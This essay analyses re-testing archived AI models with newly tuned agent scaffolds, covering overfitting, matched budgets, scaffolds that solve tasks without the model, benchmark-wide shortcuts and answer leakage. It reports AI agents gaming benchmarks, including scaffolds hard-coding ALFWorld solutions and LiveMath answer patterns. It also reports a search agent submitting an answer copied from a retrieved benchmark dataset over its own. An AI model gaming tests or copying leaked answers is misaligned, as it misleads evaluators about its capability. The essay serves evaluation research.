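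Adaptive overfitting has often turned out to be milder than the theory allows. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 contests on Kaggle, which randomly divides each contest's test items into a public and a private part. Contestants can submit repeatedly and see their public score each time, but they learn their private score only after the deadline, so a gap between the two scores is a sign of overfitting. The scores agreed closely overall in 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In the remaining contest, the organisers confirmed that the two parts weren't comparable samples. The top tenth of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically less than one percentage point.

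Research on tuning a model's settings is also fairly reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no such harm in about 60% of tuning runs. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that image-recognition models kept much the same ranking on newly collected pictures, after years of work on the old ones. A stable ranking helps someone choose between models, but re-testing an archived model requires the size of a difference, which can shrink while the ranking stays the same.

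The Kaggle result also depends on large test sets. Three of the four contests with the most submissions had more than 50,000 public items, and the fourth had 3,171. Roelofs and colleagues found substantial gaps among the top submissions in two other contests. One had only 90 public items, almost exactly the size of Terminal-Bench, and the other took all its data from seven people. They treated both as outliers because very small test sets give noisy scores and are easier to overfit. Scaffold developers also get much more detailed feedback than Kaggle contestants, who see a score but not the correct answers or the reasons for a failure.

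### Tuning on some tasks and testing on others

Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested automatic tuning by dividing Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for tuning, 10 for choosing the best version, and 34 for the final test. They used Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), but switched off the part that fetches outside scaffolds already tuned to the benchmark. The initial scaffold had only a command line. On the 34 test tasks, the mean success rate of three models was 63.2% both before and after tuning. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With ten rounds of tuning instead of five, Opus didn't improve.

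The researchers describe this as severe overfitting, but their data also fit a milder explanation, that tuning gained little to begin with. When they tuned on all 89 tasks and tested on the same 89, the mean rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. A test with 34 tasks is also too small to rule out a real improvement of a few points. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a command line and a basic prompt may already be enough for most of the tasks these models can solve, in which case no scaffold would add much.

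Tuning achieved more on software issues, and much of the gain carried over. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned scaffolds for GPT-5.4 on 50 randomly chosen issues from SWE-bench Verified and kept the other 450 for testing. Their method, HarnessCompass, rejects any edit that names a particular task, test or piece of private code. It raised the success rate from 54.0% to 66.0% on the tuning issues and from 51.6% to 60.4% on the test issues, so nearly three quarters of the gain survived. AHE, a tuning method without this rule, gained 9 points on the tuning issues and 3.1 on the test issues, so about a third survived.

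Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. With only the rule against task-specific edits, the scaffold scored 62.0% on the 50 tuning issues and 58.4% on the other 450. When they also let the agent report what had hindered it in failed runs, the tuning score rose to 66.0%, but the score on the other issues fell to 55.8%. A final step, which merged useful edits and removed redundant ones, left the tuning score at 66.0% and raised the other score to 60.4%. The tuning score alone would not have shown the 4.6-point difference between the last two scaffolds on the other issues.

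The finished scaffold also helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model it was not tuned for. Sonnet gained 8 points on the 50 tuning issues but only 3.4 on the other 450. With only 50 tuning issues, the difference may be chance, but we would also expect it if part of the scaffold were fitted to those issues regardless of which model uses it. An evaluator who tunes a scaffold with a recent model and then runs an archived model on the same tasks could therefore overestimate the gain. All 500 issues come from the same twelve software projects, and one project accounts for 231 of them, so the results don't show how the scaffold would do on an unfamiliar project.

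In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) found the widest range of outcomes. They gave three automatic methods 200 runs each to improve an agent based on GPT-5.5 on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Then they added 10 new hard tasks and tested the tuned agents on all 22, twice per task. The published "transfer" score covers all 22 tasks, including the 12 the methods had already seen. If those 12 contributed the same number of successes to this score as to the earlier score on them alone, the results on the new tasks can be found by subtraction. On that assumption, the untuned agent succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts at the new tasks, compared with 7 for the agent tuned by GEPA, 14 for Meta Harness and 13 for RELAI-VCL.

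The table gives the gains from both studies in percentage points.

| Tuning method | Tasks | Gain on tuning tasks | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | SWE-bench Verified | +9.0 | +3.1 |
| HarnessCompass | SWE-bench Verified | +12.0 | +8.8 |
| GEPA | Terminal-Bench 2.0, hard | +8.3 | −15 |
| Meta Harness | Terminal-Bench 2.0, hard | +4.2 | +20 |
| RELAI-VCL | Terminal-Bench 2.0, hard | +16.7 | +15 |

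The edits help explain the lower three rows. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons about particular tasks. Meta Harness changed how the scaffold detects that a command has finished and how it handles badly formed tool calls, which could matter on any task. RELAI-VCL rejects edits that break tasks the agent could already solve, and it added general checks before the agent declares a task complete. But each figure for new tasks rests on 20 attempts, so GEPA's loss amounts to three attempts and could easily be due to chance. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, who work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL, present it as the best method at transfer, although Meta Harness did slightly better on the new tasks alone.

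Developers can make overfitting harder by changing the tasks in every round. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) let four models rewrite their own scaffolds over five rounds, each with 60 new tasks from five benchmarks. A fix that suited only one task didn't help in the next round, because no task was repeated. The procedure also kept every new version that ran properly, whatever its score, so no version could be selected because of a lucky result.

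On held-out tasks from the same benchmarks, GLM-5.3 gained 5.3 points and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.0, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. The weaker GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which may be noise. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2 points. It had written code that deleted old messages to save space, and then cut the history it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. On tasks that involved talking to a user, the code also deleted the user's requests, and the model searched for them until time ran out.

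Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out. Its average score on five benchmarks not used for tuning rose by 12.5 points, but one benchmark accounted for most of that gain. On that benchmark, the initial scaffold passed full-length search results to the model, which often exceeded its input limit and ended the run. Once the scaffold shortened the results, the score rose from 34% to 90%. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero.

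Repairs of this kind transfer well because they remove what METR would call spurious failures, which may occur on any task. How much they add depends on how bad the original scaffold was. Xu's experiment started from a 49-line program without time limits or any protection against long outputs, and the tuned scaffolds of the three models that improved were about as good as the products that engineers had built. If the first evaluators of an archived model used a similarly bare program, a re-test may show a large gain that carries over to new tasks. If they had already fixed such problems, more of any further gain may be specific to the tuning tasks.

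### Extra attempts can pass for a better scaffold

A new scaffold may also score higher because it gives the model more attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared tuning with plain repetition on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using the benchmark's own unit tests (short programs that check whether a solution works) as feedback. With the initial scaffold and a single attempt, the three models solved 67.6% of the tasks on average. When they had five attempts with the same scaffold and the tests were used to pick a successful one, they solved 82.0%. With a scaffold produced by five rounds of tuning, they solved 69.7%.

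The 82.0% for plain repetition and the 69.7% for the tuned scaffold aren't directly comparable. The first figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts passes, while the second allows only one attempt. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues also counted any success in five for the tuning method, it reached 79.0%, which cut repetition's lead from about 12 points to 3. When the tests weren't available and the model had to choose among its own five attempts, repetition reached 72.3%, compared with 67.4% for the tuned scaffold.

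These figures also show that some tasks in the benchmark are much harder than others. If every task had a 67.6% chance of success on each attempt, five independent attempts would solve 99.6% of them (1 − 0.324⁵). The actual figure was 82.0%, so the models failed some tasks every time. Because difficulty is uneven, choosing among 20 scaffolds on this benchmark probably inflates the score by nearer 6 points than 10.

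For a re-test, a matched budget means giving the old scaffold the same number of attempts and tokens as the new one, and the same feedback. Suppose the 2023 scaffold in the GPT-4 example made one attempt per task, and the 2026 scaffold makes five and submits the one it rates best. If the old scaffold solves 33 tasks when it also makes five attempts and chooses among them the same way, then 13 of the 15 extra points come from the additional attempts and 2 from the design. The 13 points may still matter, because anyone who pays for five attempts can get them, but they aren't evidence that scaffolds have improved since 2023.

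Feedback is part of the budget because it can help more than extra computation. An agent can use hidden unit tests to find out which of its attempts is right, but few people would have such tests for a task they haven't yet solved. Tuning also uses up attempts. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi allowed 200 runs on 12 tasks, almost 17 per task, but didn't let their baseline use those runs for repeated attempts. Repeated attempts alone might have produced some of the gains on the tuning tasks.

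### Tuning to one task at a time

Tuning clearly beat repetition when the tasks were unfamiliar and the agent could change its tools while working on them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Agents score higher by finishing levels and by using few actions compared with a human player. Each agent could take up to 2,000 actions per game. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could also keep notes and write its own tools and instructions during the game. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2.

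One game shows where such a gain can come from. GPT-5.6 Terra misjudged the size of some symbols and couldn't compare them reliably by eye. When it could only keep notes, it tried one combination after another and had finished one of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote a program that compared the symbols pixel by pixel and finished all six levels in 256 actions.

The experiment had no held-out games, so it doesn't show that a scaffold tuned on one game would help with the next. A tool for comparing one game's symbols may be useless in another. But each agent started every game with the same prompt and tools and had to adapt within the same limit, so the result is evidence for letting the model build tools as it goes. The main reservation is that developers had already worked on these public games. The initial scaffold was a reduced version of VISTA, whose makers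 report perfect scores on all 25 games with Claude Opus 5.

### When it is fair to tune for the test

Overfitting is a problem because people usually use a score to predict performance on untested tasks. In some safety evaluations, however, the tested task is itself the danger. Suppose evaluators are worried that a model could break into one type of industrial controller, and they have that controller in their laboratory. A determined attacker would study the failed attempts, rewrite the scaffold and try again, just as the evaluators can. Both would want the scaffold to include advice that works only on this controller, though such advice would be a flaw in a general scaffold. Evaluators who refused to tune the scaffold would probably underestimate the danger.

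This defence works only if attackers could do the same tuning, which requires a way to practise and a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Someone who owns a copy of the controller has both, so it's fair to count a success in any of five attempts. An attacker who gets one try at a live system, and sets off an alarm by failing, can't tune this way. Similarly, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi argue that tuning methods depend on repeating a task and scoring it reliably, but developers of commercial agents often have only a record of one failed run and no way to reproduce it.

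When these conditions hold, the evaluators can claim that this model, with this amount of tuning and this kind of feedback, can do this task. They should confirm the result with fresh runs of the finished scaffold, since the run that led them to choose it may have been lucky. They also need to check that the model is still doing the difficult part of the task. In the GPT-4 example, an evaluator who tuned on the 100 tasks could say that people can get gpt-4-0613 to solve 35 of them. That would fairly correct a claim made in 2023 that no scaffold could get the model past 20.

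The defence doesn't support a claim that gpt-4-0613 can solve 35% of similar programming tasks, a comparison with a model that nobody tuned for, or an estimate of how much scaffolds in general have improved. All of these depend on performance on tasks outside the tuned set. Many safety benchmarks raise the same difficulty because their tasks stand in for real-world ones. A hacking exercise, for example, represents attacks on real systems, and no attacker would spend weeks tuning a scaffold for the exercise.

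For stand-in tasks, evaluators could treat tuning as part of the test. They would choose several targets that played no part in developing the method, allow the same number of tuning runs on each, and then score the finished scaffolds with fresh attempts. The result would estimate how well a determined user could get the old model to perform on a new target with that much effort. The ARC-AGI-3 experiment comes close to this design, except that it used public games and reported the best score reached during each run.

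## When does the scaffold do the work instead of the model?

A tuned scaffold's high score on new tasks can still be a poor measure of the archived model, because other parts of the system may be solving the tasks. Suppose the 2026 scaffold in the GPT-4 example contains a program that solves ten of the 100 tasks by itself. The second evaluator would credit those ten to gpt-4-0613, even though the scaffold would also solve them with a much weaker model. Such points can come from rules in the scaffold's code, from patterns shared by all the tasks in a benchmark, or from a newer model that helps the old one.

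### Rules written into the code

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, found an extreme case in ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. In a typical task, the player must find a tomato, cool it and put it on a table, choosing from a list of allowed actions at each step. The tuning method Meta-Harness used Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite a scaffold for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. The scaffold grew from 66 to 503 lines of code, and the success rate on the 50 tuning games rose from 0% to 100%.

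The finished scaffold never called Qwen. It used fixed text patterns to pick out the object and the destination from the task description, and a table of likely locations for 47 objects. It also had recipes, such as using the fridge to cool an object and the microwave to heat one. Ordinary code chose every action, so the score would have been the same with any other model in Qwen's place.

Testing on new tasks wouldn't have revealed that the scaffold was playing the games instead of Qwen, because the scaffold also won 93.3% of the held-out games. None of the 50 tuning games involved cooling an object, yet the scaffold's code contained steps for doing so. Ding and colleagues suggest that Opus wrote prior knowledge of this fairly well-known benchmark into the scaffold. The scaffold's ability to play these games isn't evidence that Qwen can play them.

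Engineers may want the scaffold to do the work, since code is cheaper to run than a model. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tested saved skills for robot tasks such as stacking two bowls. The skills succeeded in 148 of 150 trials without a model, and in 147 when a language model read the instructions and made the decisions. The paper concludes that the capability "resides in the package", so an evaluator who credited those 147 successes to the language model would mistake the package's capability for the model's.

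### Dividing a gain into parts

To find out where a tuned scaffold's gain comes from, Ding and colleagues compare it with two further versions. One is the original scaffold with as much computation per task as the tuned one uses, for example ten attempts and a majority vote. The other is the tuned scaffold with its known shortcuts switched off. The gain then has three parts:

extra computation = S(original, more computation) − S(original)

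overfitting = S(tuned) − S(tuned, shortcuts off)

remainder = S(tuned, shortcuts off) − S(original, more computation)

In the GPT-4 example, suppose the original scaffold solves 24 tasks instead of 20 when given the larger budget, and the new scaffold solves 29 instead of 35 without its shortcuts. Then 4 of the 15 points come from extra computation, 6 from overfitting and 5 from everything else.

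Ding and colleagues use "overfitting" more broadly than the rest of this discussion does. They apply it to any mechanism that exploits a pattern specific to the benchmark or the tuning tasks, even if the mechanism also works on held-out tasks. An AI agent searches the scaffold for such mechanisms, and a person reviews its findings. Any shortcut they miss is counted in the remainder, so the remainder is an upper limit on general improvement.

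The method was applied to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and tuning method, and 21 showed a statistically significant gain. In those 21, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. Together, these two factors made up more than half of the gain in 14 cases.

These averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Overfitting averaged 85% of the gain in the 13 cases from ALFWorld and LiveMath (a multiple-choice mathematics test), but 3% in the other eight, which came from SWE-bench Verified and a test of creative associations. The table shows some individual cases. Gains are in percentage points, and the last three columns are percentages of the gain.

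| Benchmark | Model | Gain | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-0.8B | +100.0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMath | Qwen3.5-0.8B | +77.1 | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| LiveMath | Claude Opus 4.8 | +48.6 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-4B | +27.1 | 23 | 23 | 54 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-30B | +33.3 | 0 | 6 | 94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-27B | +8.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

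Qwen3-30B gained mostly from a repair that could help on any coding task: the new scaffold detected when it had failed to read the model's command. Qwen3-4B's scaffold combined general repairs with a rule that warned the model whenever its changes grew beyond a few lines. Successful fixes in the tuning set were usually short, but the rule could discourage the model from making a correct longer fix. The remainder is only an upper limit, as the last row shows. The method found no shortcut in Qwen3.6-27B's scaffold, yet that scaffold did worse than the original on held-out issues.

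### Shortcuts that a whole benchmark shares

In LiveMath, 21 of the 35 tuning questions included the same option, which stated that one of the other options was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. This option also appeared in 53 of the 124 held-out questions, and it was the right answer every time in both sets. Three tuning methods found the pattern. One generated code that selected the option without calling the model, and the other two added instructions that favoured it.

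With the code version, Qwen3.5-0.8B got all 53 of those held-out questions right but only 22 of the other 71. Matching a string of text accounted for 43 percentage points of its 60% overall score. Someone who saw only the improvement on held-out questions could have mistaken it for an improvement in mathematical ability.

*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a pattern a benchmark-wide shortcut. The shortcut is typically in the protocol, which is how a benchmark presents its tasks, including file names, the order of search results and the format of tool outputs. Held-out tasks usually use the same protocol as the tuning tasks, so a scaffold that exploits it scores higher on both sets.

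The main example is OfficeQA, a set of 246 questions about US Treasury bulletins. More than half of the questions mention a scale such as millions, and 95% of the lines that state a unit come directly before a table. A scaffold could therefore include an instruction to look for units in the line above a table. This instruction would also help on held-out questions, but it might fail on documents with a different layout.

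Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol tune a scaffold for itself. The first tuned version had the model keep an explicit unit with every number and loosened its search queries. A second agent, the Challenger, then looked for a change to the protocol that would reduce the scaffold's gain without changing the questions, answers or documents. Its hypothesis was that the scaffold depended on units and notes being in their usual positions.

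The researchers tested a simpler change. They moved the text of each search result into a new field labelled as table context, without reordering it. On the 49 tuning questions, the tuned scaffold's gain over the plain one fell from 8.2 points to −5.1, so it did worse than the plain one under the new format. On 24 fresh questions, with five attempts at each, the change reduced the gain by 14 points.

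The gain evidently depended on the format of the search results, but the explanation involving units is a conjecture. The unit lines were still directly above their tables after the change, and the tuned scaffold's score didn't change further when the researchers also moved notes and units in front of the tables. Perhaps the scaffold's new instructions worked badly with an unfamiliar format, which would be a weakness but not a shortcut.

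The same researchers built a synthetic benchmark, Syn-Ledger, and planted shortcuts in it. Each question requires figures from two of twelve documents, and those two usually had shorter file names, shallower folders and earlier places in the search results. A tuning method called HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points on this version but only 3.0 after the researchers removed these patterns, a drop of 8.7 points (confidence interval 2.4 to 14.9). However, the original scaffold's score also fell, from 82% to 15%. The second version was far harder, so a point gained on it may not be equivalent to a point gained on the first.

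On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs, HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.6 to 3.8 points when the researchers put tags around the issue text and reversed the order of fields in tool outputs. There were 21 held-out tasks with five attempts at each, so its lead shrank from nine successes to four, which could be chance. The researchers' own method adds each confirmed protocol change to the conditions for further tuning. Its final scaffold kept 10.5 points of its 11.4-point gain under the same change.

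### Help from a newer model

In the ALFWorld case, the newer model had finished its contribution before the test began. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) makes this a deliberate method, in which a stronger model builds a scaffold for a weaker one and may use fixed code to process the weaker model's inputs and outputs. The newer model can also pass on written advice. In *Search2Skill* (2026), instructions collected by an 8-billion-parameter model raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 46.3% to 50.4%.

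Written help still leaves much for the weaker model to do. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) examined runs in which weak models failed even with such instructions, and in 86% of them the model broke a requirement already in the instructions. *SkillMentor* (2026) found that weaker models benefited less from instructions learned with a stronger model than from those learned with the weaker model itself. If gpt-4-0613 succeeds with a newer model's general advice, this shows at least that it can follow the advice.

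A newer model can also take part in the test, as a judge or an adviser. Suppose gpt-4-0613 makes five attempts at each of the 100 tasks, and at least one attempt is right on 33 of them. It might pick a correct attempt on 25 tasks when choosing for itself, while a 2026 model acting as judge might pick one on 32. The old model wrote all 32 solutions, but the extra seven points come from the newer model's skill at recognising correct answers. A judge that only selects can't raise the score above 33, but an adviser can, because it may supply a step that the old model would not have found.

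Some benchmarks need a second model to play a person, such as the customer in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 as the customer. GPT-4o's success rate differed by 27 points between two scaffolds, although that is only four of 15 tasks, with one attempt at each. Haiku played the customer in both, so the difference isn't due to a change of customer. But comparing either result with an older score that used a different simulated customer would mix the effects of changing the scaffold and changing the customer.

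Whether a newer model's help should count depends on the claim. In a risk assessment, an attacker who can consult a 2026 model during the task could probably give it the whole task, so the old model may add little danger. But a newer model needs to write a file of instructions only once, and then anyone with a copy of the old model can use it. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a commercial version of this, in which software turns a stronger model's successes into skills for a cheaper one. An evaluator could fairly report what the old model achieves with such a file if the report names the file and the model that wrote it.

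### Removing or replacing the model

The simplest check is to replace the archived model with a stub that returns an empty reply or a random allowed action. In the ALFWorld case, the score would have stayed at 100%. On LiveMath, the code would still have answered the 53 questions with the unusual option. Any points the scaffold still earns with the stub don't depend on the archived model.

Points that disappear are harder to interpret, because the scaffold may have crashed when it got an empty reply. The shortcut may also be in the instructions instead of the code. Another tuning method wrote much the same ALFWorld recipes in plain English for Qwen3.5-4B, and Ding and colleagues attributed 44% of the resulting gain to overfitting. With no model to read the recipes, the score would probably collapse, and all the lost points would be credited to the model.

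A weaker model is often a better replacement because it can read instructions. If GPT-3.5 trailed gpt-4-0613 by 15 points in the old scaffold and by only 2 in the new one, much of gpt-4-0613's score in the new scaffold would probably come from the scaffold. But a large gap doesn't prove that the stronger model solved the hard part itself, because the weaker model may have failed to follow instructions that contained most of the solution.

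When evaluators test several models with several scaffolds, they can statistically separate the sources of variation in scores. *MedicalHarness* (2026) does this for the model, the scaffold, their interaction (some scaffolds suit some models better) and differences between repeated runs. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, across many benchmarks, the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects. This suggests that cases like ALFWorld are unusual among scaffolds in general use. However, the paper's formula has no term for the interaction, and an average over many benchmarks can hide a scaffold that contains the solutions to one of them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* also notes that public comparisons of scaffolds cannot show which component is responsible for a difference.

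### Changing the protocol

To look for benchmark-wide shortcuts, evaluators can rename files, shuffle answer options or rearrange tool outputs, and then run both the old and the new scaffold again. The quantity to compare is the gain:

loss of gain = gain under the original protocol − gain under the changed protocol.

If the change makes the tasks harder for both scaffolds equally, their scores fall by the same amount and the loss is zero. Before each run, Zhu and colleagues automatically checked that the questions, answers, available information, tool limits and scoring had not changed.

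The loss is noisy because it combines four scores. If each score has a standard error of 5 points and the errors are independent, the loss has a standard error of 10 points. Using the same tasks in all four runs reduces the error somewhat. The check also finds only the dependencies that the evaluators think to disturb. For example, renaming files wouldn't affect a scaffold that exploits the order of search results.

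A scaffold that loses its gain when the protocol changes isn't necessarily overfitted. If real users will always receive tool outputs in one fixed format, a scaffold that depends on that format is well suited to its job. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask which features the real setting guarantees. They also accept that a protocol change can remove the gain from a sensible but fragile edit.

### Listing the models and reading the transcripts

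Evaluators should log every model call, including calls to judges, summarisers and simulated users, and record the model's exact name, its role and the number of tokens. Such a log would have shown that the ALFWorld scaffold made no model calls. Once the log has identified the helpers, evaluators can put the archived model in each one's role and measure how far the score falls.

A test log won't include a model that only wrote the scaffold, so evaluators also need a record of how the developers built it. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 answered questions about company filings, while GPT-5.6 Sol had written changes to the scaffold and graded the answers. A log limited to the agent's own calls would have listed only GPT-5.4.

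Transcripts can show which steps the model took and which the scaffold supplied. If gpt-4-0613 finds a bug after its prompt has named the faulty file, the success is weaker evidence of the model's ability than if it had searched for the file itself. Evaluators should read transcripts of successful runs as well as failures, along with the scaffold's code, because a transcript may show an action without showing whether the model or a fixed rule chose it. Readers can still disagree about what counts as a shortcut. For example, advice to look for a tomato on the kitchen counter is useful in many real homes, but in ALFWorld it also gives away part of the solution.

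## How can test items reach a model whose weights were already frozen?

Answers leaked after a model's weights were frozen can't reach it through those weights. The weights of gpt-4-0613, for example, date from 2023, so they can't contain a solution that someone posted in 2025, and running the model doesn't change them. If the provider has quietly replaced the weights, the new ones may contain the solution, but then the evaluator is testing a different model.

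A model's answer depends on both its weights and the text it receives during the task. In a 2026 re-test, that text can include worked examples, notes from earlier runs, web pages and files, all written after 2023. Evaluators may also fine-tune the model before the test, which changes its weights.

### What a leak adds to the score

The effect of a leak depends on how many items it covers and how much it helps with each:

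inflation = share of items leaked × (success with the leak − success without it).

If 10% of the items leak and success on them rises from 40% to 95%, the score rises by 0.10 × 55 = 5.5 points. In the GPT-4 example, if a leak raises success on a task from 20% to 95%, 20 of the 100 tasks would have to leak to produce all 15 extra points.

An evaluator who can count the leaked items can work out the most they could have raised the score, without knowing how much each leak helped. Five leaked tasks out of 100 can't add more than five points, and they add nothing if the model would have solved those five anyway.

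### Answers in prompts and notes

Many scaffolds include a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used such a scaffold on the airline tasks of TAU-bench (τ-bench), the test of customer-service agents. The scaffold came from the benchmark's official repository and loaded its examples from a file that contained items from the test set. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with several models when it found the problem by searching the logs with Docent, a tool that uses language models to read transcripts.

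The team excluded all results from this scaffold and did not estimate how much the leak had raised them. This kind of leak can affect a model regardless of its training date. If the second evaluator had given gpt-4-0613 the same file, the model's prompt would have contained test items, and the extra points would have looked like the benefit of a better scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues point out that no one could have found the problem from the accuracy figures alone.

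They consider all accuracy measurements with this scaffold meaningless, which may be slightly too strong. An evaluator who knew which items were in the file could drop them and score the rest. This smaller test might be usable, but the remaining items would still need checking, because an example can also help the model with a very similar task.

Memory can leak answers in the same way. Some agents save notes after each task and read them before the next. If such an agent attempts the 100 tasks twice, it may start the second round with notes on solutions that passed. An evaluator can prevent this by clearing the memory before the scored run or by keeping only notes from other tasks. Tuning can also fit a scaffold to the test tasks without revealing any answers, so an answer-free prompt doesn't rule out overfitting.

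### Answers found by searching the web

The first evaluator in the GPT-4 example gave the model a command line but no web search. A 2026 scaffold may well include a browser, and people have had three years to post copies of the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, named this problem search-time contamination. It occurs when a search returns material from the test set that contains clues to an answer.

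One study checked whether three search agents from the company Perplexity retrieved copies of the tests they were taking from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The agents did so on about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 2–4% on GPQA. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the answer in the dataset, and submitted the dataset's answer.

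Questions with leaked answers might simply be easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. These questions made up only 3.4% of HLE, so the drop changes the overall score by about half a point at most. The agents may also have found answers on other sites. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

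Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaked answers on any website. They ran the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions, including parts of HLE and of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. A language model judged whether the retrieved pages revealed the answer. The third column of the table shows the share of questions for which the pages revealed it. All scores are percentages.

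| Questions from | Number | Answer retrieved | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3 | 72 | 87 |
| MMLU | 544 | 7.7 | 92 | 95 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0 | 73 | 76 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7 | 89 | 91 |
| HLE | 149 | 2.0 | 15 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9 | 28 | 41 |

On MedXpertQA, search raised the score by 12 points, but the agent retrieved the answer to fewer than 1% of the questions. Detected leaks therefore account for less than one of the 12 points, and most of the gain must have come from something else, such as ordinary medical information.

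Leaks mattered more on MedMCQA, where the agent got about 95% of the 507 leaked questions right. The leaks added about 5.4 points of the 15-point gain if the agent would otherwise have scored 72% on those questions, as it did without search, and about 2.5 points if it would have scored 85%, as it did with search on the other questions. Both estimates assume that the leaked questions are about as hard as the rest.

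Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on HLE. That figure appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all the HLE questions, 24.8%, and its score on those where its search returned no links to benchmark or exam sites, 20.8%. But the agent retrieved the answer to only three of the 149 HLE questions, which can add at most two points. The rest may come from leaks the detector missed, from differences between the two groups of questions, or from chance. In a check against human labels on Medbullets, the detector found 83% of the leaks.

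Widespread leakage doesn't always raise scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it had little room to improve. An archived model with a much lower score without search could gain far more from the same pages.

Agents also don't always use the answers they find. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, in which an agent came across the official answer. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the answer in the benchmark's dataset but didn't use it. Counting every retrieved answer as copied would therefore overstate how often agents copy.

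### Answers left in the task environment

An agent without web access may still find a solution in its working files. SWE-bench gives an agent a software project as it was before a bug was fixed. If the project folder includes the full version history, that history may contain the later fix, which the agent can read with an ordinary command.

Re-testing adds another risk, because later releases of the software usually include the fix. A 2026 agent that can download packages could install the current release, compare it with the old code, and copy the fix. A programmer might sensibly do the same at work, but success by this method is weak evidence of how the model would handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

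### Newer models that remember the test

A newer model that saw test items in its own training can also pass them to an older one. OpenAI's audit *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives evidence that recent models have seen at least some of that benchmark. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. One was a Django task whose hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

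OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark, with 15 turns per attempt. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID. GPT-5 had the correct fixes and might have given them away, so in the strongest cases another model checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI didn't report what share of the 500 tasks any model had memorised.

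The same audit found a separate problem with the grading. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details such as a particular function name and so rejected correct solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. The review found about 82 faulty tasks in total, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. The share could be higher because the engineers didn't review the other 362.

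Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two also interact. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply the function name the tests require, while an equally skilled model that was never exposed to the fix will fail. OpenAI found evidence that models exposed to the problems were more likely to pass such tests. Correcting the tests would make grading fairer but wouldn't undo any memorization. It would also change the grader, so corrected scores wouldn't be directly comparable with the originals.

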